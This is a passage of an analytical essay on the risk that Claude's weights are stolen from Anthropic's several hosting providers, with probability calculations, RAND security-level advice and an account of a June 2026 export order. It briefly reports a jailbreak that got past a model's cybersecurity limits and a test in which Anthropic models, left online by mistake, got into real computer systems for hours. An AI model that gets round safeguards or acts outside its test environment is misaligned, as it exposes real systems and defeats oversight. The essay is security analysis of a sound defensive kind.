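The number of custodians depends partly on who has access to the machines. Broadcom would be a custodian if its engineers repaired the leased racks on site, and so would IREN if Microsoft ran Claude on machines it rents from IREN. The number also varies by model. Azure doesn't run Fable or Mythos, so the most capable models probably have fewer custodians than Haiku does.

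The number of custodians will probably rise in 2027, when Nscale's campus in West Virginia, Hut 8's in Louisiana and TeraWulf's in Kentucky are due to open. SpaceX could drop out that year if either side ends the lease.

Four of the five likely custodians develop rival models. Of those four, only SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic that a theft would put at risk.

Nevo and colleagues warn in their RAND report that an investor might also reach the weights by pushing the developer into a partnership that includes legitimate access. The developer might never realize that the investor had compromised it. They recommend vetting investors at SL4, the level meant to withstand state-sponsored groups. Anthropic's investors have little formal power. According to thezvi, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, while Google and Amazon get shares without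 votes. But Anthropic can't run Claude without Google's and Amazon's machines, which probably gives the two companies more influence than votes would.

### The chance of at least one theft

Nobody has published an estimate of each host's yearly risk of theft. Habryka's estimate of about 6% covers only the chance that one of three hosts would think an attempt worth the risk. The rates below are invented, so they illustrate how risks combine, not their actual size.

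Let pᵢ be the chance that someone steals the weights from host i during a given year.

1. The chance that host i gets through the year without a theft is 1 − pᵢ.
2. If thefts at different hosts are independent, the chance that every host gets through the year is the product of these numbers, ∏(1 − pᵢ).
3. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains: 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ).

The chance of theft from at least one host is the right thing to measure because nobody can recall a stolen copy. If three hosts each have a 1% chance of theft, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99³, or 3.0%. With eight such hosts, it is 7.7%. Adding a fourth host at 5% to the original three raises it to 7.8%, so one weak host can add as much risk as five hosts at 1%.

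If the current total risk is P, a new host with rate p adds p × (1 − P), which is almost all of p while P is small. A new host therefore adds nearly as much risk when Anthropic already has several others as it would if it were the only one.

The formula also shows that extra security helps most at the weakest host. In the example with the weak host, halving that host's rate lowers the total from 7.8% to 5.4%, while halving the rates of the other three lowers it only to 6.4%. Anthropic should therefore put the most effort there, if it can tell which host is weakest. SpaceX and Fluidstack have less experience of this work than the big clouds, but no public evidence shows that the weights are five times as likely to be stolen from either of them.

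### Risks that come from Anthropic itself

Some thefts wouldn't depend on which company hosts the weights. An Anthropic employee might copy them, a thief might steal a key that unlocks every copy, or an attacker might find a flaw in software that Anthropic installs at every site.

The warnings about theft in Anthropic's S-1 are largely about this kind of risk. They cover job applicants with false identities and, according to CBS News, employees whom outsiders pressure into sharing secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new base model and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Its willingness to take those risks is good evidence that it thought its own defenses needed work, but doesn't show which part of them was weak.

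If this shared risk is s, the chance of at least one theft becomes 1 − (1 − s)∏(1 − pᵢ). With s at 3%, the totals are:

| Hosts | Without the shared risk | With the shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Three at 1% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Eight at 1% | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| Three at 1% and one at 5% | 7.8% | 10.6% |

Going from three hosts to eight adds 4.6 to 4.8 percentage points to the total risk, whether or not the shared risk is included. Including the shared risk makes the new hosts look less important because the starting total is higher, so the same change multiplies it by 1.8 instead of 2.6.

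If these yearly rates held for five years, the chance of at least one theft would be about 26% with three hosts and 43% with eight. An old model is worth less to a thief once better ones are available, so later thefts in this calculation matter only if they include newer weights.

### When one flaw affects several hosts

Thefts at different hosts are unlikely to be fully independent, since several of the hosts use the same Nvidia chips and software.

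Suppose eight hosts use the same driver, and attackers can steal the weights only through a flaw in that driver, which they find in 1% of years. When they find it, all eight hosts are exposed at once. Each host's annual risk is 1%, and the chance of at least one theft is also 1%, not the 7.7% it would be if the risks were independent. However the risks are related, the chance of at least one theft is at least the highest single risk and at most the sum of all the risks. For eight hosts at 1% each, that means between 1% and 8%.

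If each host's rate of theft stays fixed, shared flaws lower the total, because eight thefts in one year are hardly worse than one when the first thief already has everything. But a shared flaw that adds to the hosts' other weaknesses raises the total, as the 3% shared risk did.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses fixed rates, but attackers can choose which host to target. Suppose a group can make one serious attempt a year, with a 1% chance of success at three of the hosts and 5% at the fourth. If it knows this, it will try the fourth, and the yearly risk from that group is 5%. Adding ten more hosts at 1% wouldn't change that risk, but adding one at 10% would double it. A weak host might also attract groups that had considered Claude's weights too difficult to steal.

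Adding hosts can also make the existing ones less safe, because Anthropic has a limited number of people who can check a host's controls, read its logs and investigate alarms. If spreading them across eight hosts raised each host's rate from 1% to 1.5%, the total would be 11.4% instead of 7.7%, before counting any shared risk. Anthropic could avoid some of this by using one set of requirements for every host, and a host like Amazon may need much less supervision than a startup.

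Mistakes are also more likely when two companies have to work together. NDTV reports that in cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, an error left the test environment connected to the internet despite instructions to turn web access off. Four of Anthropic's models then got into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Nobody stole any weights, but a similar misunderstanding over a data center's firewall could let a thief get them out.

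Finally, the formula treats every theft as equally bad. A criminal group with an old version of Haiku would do much less harm than a government with an unreleased Mythos checkpoint. Anthropic can reduce the damage by limiting which models each host receives, even if it can't reduce the number of hosts. The worst cases could cost more than anyone can insure, since Anthropic warns, according to CBS News, that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI-related incident.

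### RAND's advice on copies

Nevo and colleagues advise developers to keep copies of the weights in few places and to monitor all of them because, as in the weak-host example, strong security around most copies doesn't help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. They consider both measures critical even at SL2, which is meant to stop only professional opportunists.

Several of their recommendations for SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates, insiders and industrial spies, bear directly on Anthropic's hosts:

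- The developer stores the weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. It may keep separate copies for training, research and production, but its researchers can't make more.
- Several people, including a senior executive, approve each new full copy, such as one for a new data center. At most 20 people are able to make copies.
- Any cloud network that stores the weights is reserved for sensitive data. The report's example is AWS's government cloud, as opposed to ordinary AWS.
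- The developer or a high-end security company guards the data center, rather than the owner of the building.
- No outside service has access to the weights, and any supplier that could reach sensitive material has security as good as the developer's.

Anthropic clearly departs from some of RAND's SL3 recommendations. Bedrock runs Claude in ordinary AWS regions, in accounts that Amazon's team controls, and under its 2025 plans Anthropic relied on its hosts for physical security. However, Anthropic never promised to meet SL3, and the RAND team presents its lists as a guide, not a compliance standard. The experts it interviewed also disagreed about some of the details of SL3.

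A service with millions of users needs more than a handful of copies of the weights, but Anthropic could still follow much of the advice. It could keep the stored files, which are easier to steal than the copies in the chips, at only a few locations and send the weights over the network when machines start. This would make restarts slower, especially at distant sites.

Having many hosts also makes a slow theft harder to notice. A thief may not need the whole file, because a rougher version with four bits per weight can still work well. In models that use different groups of weights for different requests, even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous. Nevo and colleagues therefore recommend setting limits on outgoing data as if the file were at most a tenth of its actual size. A thief who broke into several hosts could take a different part from each, and the transfer from each would be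 modest. Anthropic would have to add up the traffic from all of them to recognize the theft, but it can't log in to the machines on Bedrock.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes much stricter sites that would serve models at SL5, the security level meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. They would use components with mathematically verified designs and "data diodes", which let data travel in only one direction. RAND says developers could build such sites now with proven technology, though in 2024 Nevo and colleagues still considered SL5 out of reach.

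These sites would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so they would not suit a busy consumer app or a model that Anthropic updates often. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Anthropic could in principle serve its most dangerous models from a few such sites and leave the rest in ordinary clouds, but it would have to keep the dangerous ones off Bedrock to get the full benefit.

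### More kinds of chip, more software

Anthropic's hosts use different chips, and a program built for one kind won't run on another. Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs each need their own drivers, firmware and compiler (the program that turns the model's calculations into instructions for the chip). Anthropic has to adapt Claude to each kind, check that its answers are equally good on all of them, and find faults that may appear on only one, such as the TPU compiler bug of 2025.

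Much of this software handles readable weights, so all of it needs protection. A key server that uses attestation must also recognize every approved version. If Anthropic had four kinds of chip and allowed three software versions on each, the server would have to accept 12 sets of fingerprints. If any of the 12 belonged to a bad version, the server could release the key to an unsafe machine. RAND's SL3 is mainly about reducing the amount of code that an attacker can probe, and supporting more chips increases that amount.

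Using several kinds of chip does little to prevent theft of the weights, because a thief needs only one copy. It is more useful for keeping Claude available, since it limits how many machines a single flaw can affect, and Anthropic could switch those off and continue serving customers from the others.

### Why two hosts can't easily hold half of Claude each

If Anthropic gave half the weights to one company and half to another, neither could run Claude alone. This would help protect against a dishonest host, but it would make Claude slow and give thieves a new way to steal the weights.

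If one host has the first half of the model's layers and a second host has the rest, the first host does its part of the calculation for each token and sends the result to the second. The second host finishes the calculation and sends back the chosen token, which the first host needs to start on the next one.

Light takes about 2.5 milliseconds to travel 500 kilometers through a fiber cable, so a round trip between sites that far apart takes at least 5 milliseconds. A model that normally writes 100 tokens per second spends 10 milliseconds on each, so adding one round trip per token would slow it to 67 tokens per second. If the sites were 4,000 kilometers apart, it would slow to 20. The chips could serve other users during the wait, but every user would get slower answers.

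Splitting the model by layers also gives each host a set of complete layers to study. A safer method would scramble every layer so that neither host's half meant anything alone, but the hosts would then have to exchange data at each layer. With 100 layers and 500 kilometers between the hosts, these exchanges would take half a second per token.

Even the simpler split needs a fast connection. If the result passed between the halves is 16,000 two-byte numbers, that is 32 kilobytes per token. A group of chips producing 10,000 tokens per second across all users would send 320 megabytes per second to the other company. A thief who took over that connection could send out 2 terabytes in less than two hours. Anthropic would have to give up the tight limits on outgoing data that make a dedicated site hard to steal from.

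The arrangement would also be less reliable, because an outage at either host would stop Claude. Keeping the encrypted file with one company and the key server elsewhere is far more practical, though it doesn't protect the weights once they are in the chips.

### What several hosts protect against

Extra hosts make Anthropic less likely to lose all its computing capacity, because every host would have to fail at once. They don't reduce the risk of theft, because a failure at any one host is enough for the weights to be stolen.

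Suppose each host has a 5% chance per year of becoming unavailable to Anthropic for a long time, that these failures are independent, and that any failures in the same year overlap. The yearly chance of losing access through every host is then 5% with one host, 0.25% with two, and about 0.01% with three. The next table adds a 1% chance of an event that stops all the hosts together and compares the result with the chance of theft, using the earlier theft rates of 1% per host and 3% shared.

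| Number of hosts | At least one theft | Loss of every host |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 10.5% | 1.0% |

A second host removes most of the risk of losing all access, and a third removes nearly all of the remaining risk that extra hosts can remove. Each host after that adds to the risk of theft and does almost nothing to prevent a complete shutdown.

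Continuity is therefore a poor argument for a sixth or seventh host. Capacity is a better one, and it could justify having more than three. Anthropic signed with SpaceX because it needed more chips quickly, and a backup was at most a secondary benefit. But Anthropic could sometimes get capacity by buying more from a host that already has the weights.

Losing one host is much more likely than losing all of them, and how much the remaining hosts help in that case depends on spare capacity. If Anthropic is using 90% of its serving machines and loses a host with 20% of them, the remaining 80% can handle only eight-ninths of the requests. To keep handling all requests after losing a host with 40% of the machines, it would normally have to leave 40% idle. Anthropic was short of chips for much of 2026, so it couldn't leave that many unused.

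In an emergency, Anthropic could serve customers from some of the machines it uses for research and training, which account for most of its computing bill. But not all of those machines have suitable chips, and a customer who buys Claude through Bedrock can't simply be moved to a machine in Memphis. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that its other infrastructure might not make up for the loss or serious disruption of a large site, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

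A common supplier also limits the protection that additional hosts provide. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic told investors it depends on advanced chips made in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC. TSMC has already been unable to meet demand at times, according to Hindustan Times. An earthquake or a conflict with China could delay new machines for several hosts at once. Existing machines would continue to run, so a delay would mainly threaten Anthropic's growth.

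### Hosts that are also rivals

A host can cause trouble even when its systems are working. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns that the large cloud companies might favor their own AI models in pricing, prominence and access to computing capacity. They can also see some of Anthropic's prices and commercial terms because they sell Claude as well as host it.

Having several hosts should help Anthropic resist a price rise, since it can offer new business to a competitor. It has less power over the minimum amounts it has already promised to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic describes moving its work to another provider as "costly, time-consuming" and possibly bad for efficiency. The long contracts do offer some protection, because a host would have to keep supplying the machines to get Anthropic's money.

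If one of these three stopped serving Claude, Anthropic would lose customers as well as chips. Some of those customers could switch to Anthropic's own service, but a bank or government agency might need months to approve it.

The weights file is the easiest thing to move. Sending 2 terabytes over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes less than three minutes, so a backup host doesn't need a copy in advance if it has suitable chips free and Anthropic has tested its software there. Anthropic could sign a contract with such a host, send the weights only in an emergency, and get much of the protection without the yearly risk of theft. The difficulty is the cost of leaving expensive chips idle. If Anthropic uses them for everyday work instead, it has to keep the weights there all the time.

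A host's failure could also cause financial problems for Anthropic, because most of its revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, while many of its computing costs are fixed. According to NDTV Profit, slower growth could strain Anthropic's finances and make a default more likely. Signing more long contracts therefore reduces its dependence on any one company but adds another way to lose access.

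### The export order of June 2026

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had launched only days earlier. The order, issued under export-control powers, applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

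This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic didn't try to separate its customers by nationality, which would have been difficult because many requests come from a company's internal tools or automated agents, with no sign of which employee is behind them.

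The government was worried about a jailbreak that could bypass the limits on using Fable 5 for cybersecurity work. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments" (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*).

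Having several hosts didn't help, because the shutdown covered Anthropic's app, its API and partner platforms such as Bedrock, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. A host in Norway or Britain wouldn't have helped either, because the order applied to foreign nationals everywhere. The 1% shared risk in the last table represents this kind of event. One order isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate, but for Anthropic's newest models the true figure may well be above 1%.

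One of Anthropic's hosts had a part in the order. The government said that a trusted partner had found the way around Fable's safeguards, and CNN identified that partner as Amazon. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) also mentions warnings from Amazon and other companies. Finding a jailbreak requires only the ability to send prompts, so Amazon didn't need its copy of the weights. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted as a rival, and it lost its own sales of both models on Bedrock. But the episode shows that a host can affect Anthropic's business without using its access to the machines that hold the weights.

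The government relaxed the order in stages. On 27 June, Anthropic announced that it could again offer Mythos 5 to some US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to reports cited by Engadget. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to add filters that block more cybersecurity requests. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so three of its hosts will help shape the standard for similar warnings.

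The order restricted who could use the models, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic or its hosts deleted the weights. If the files stayed where they were, the risk of theft continued for almost three weeks while most customers could not use either model. A second model was a better backup than a second data center in this case, because customers who could switch to Opus 4.8 kept working, often on the same hosts as before.
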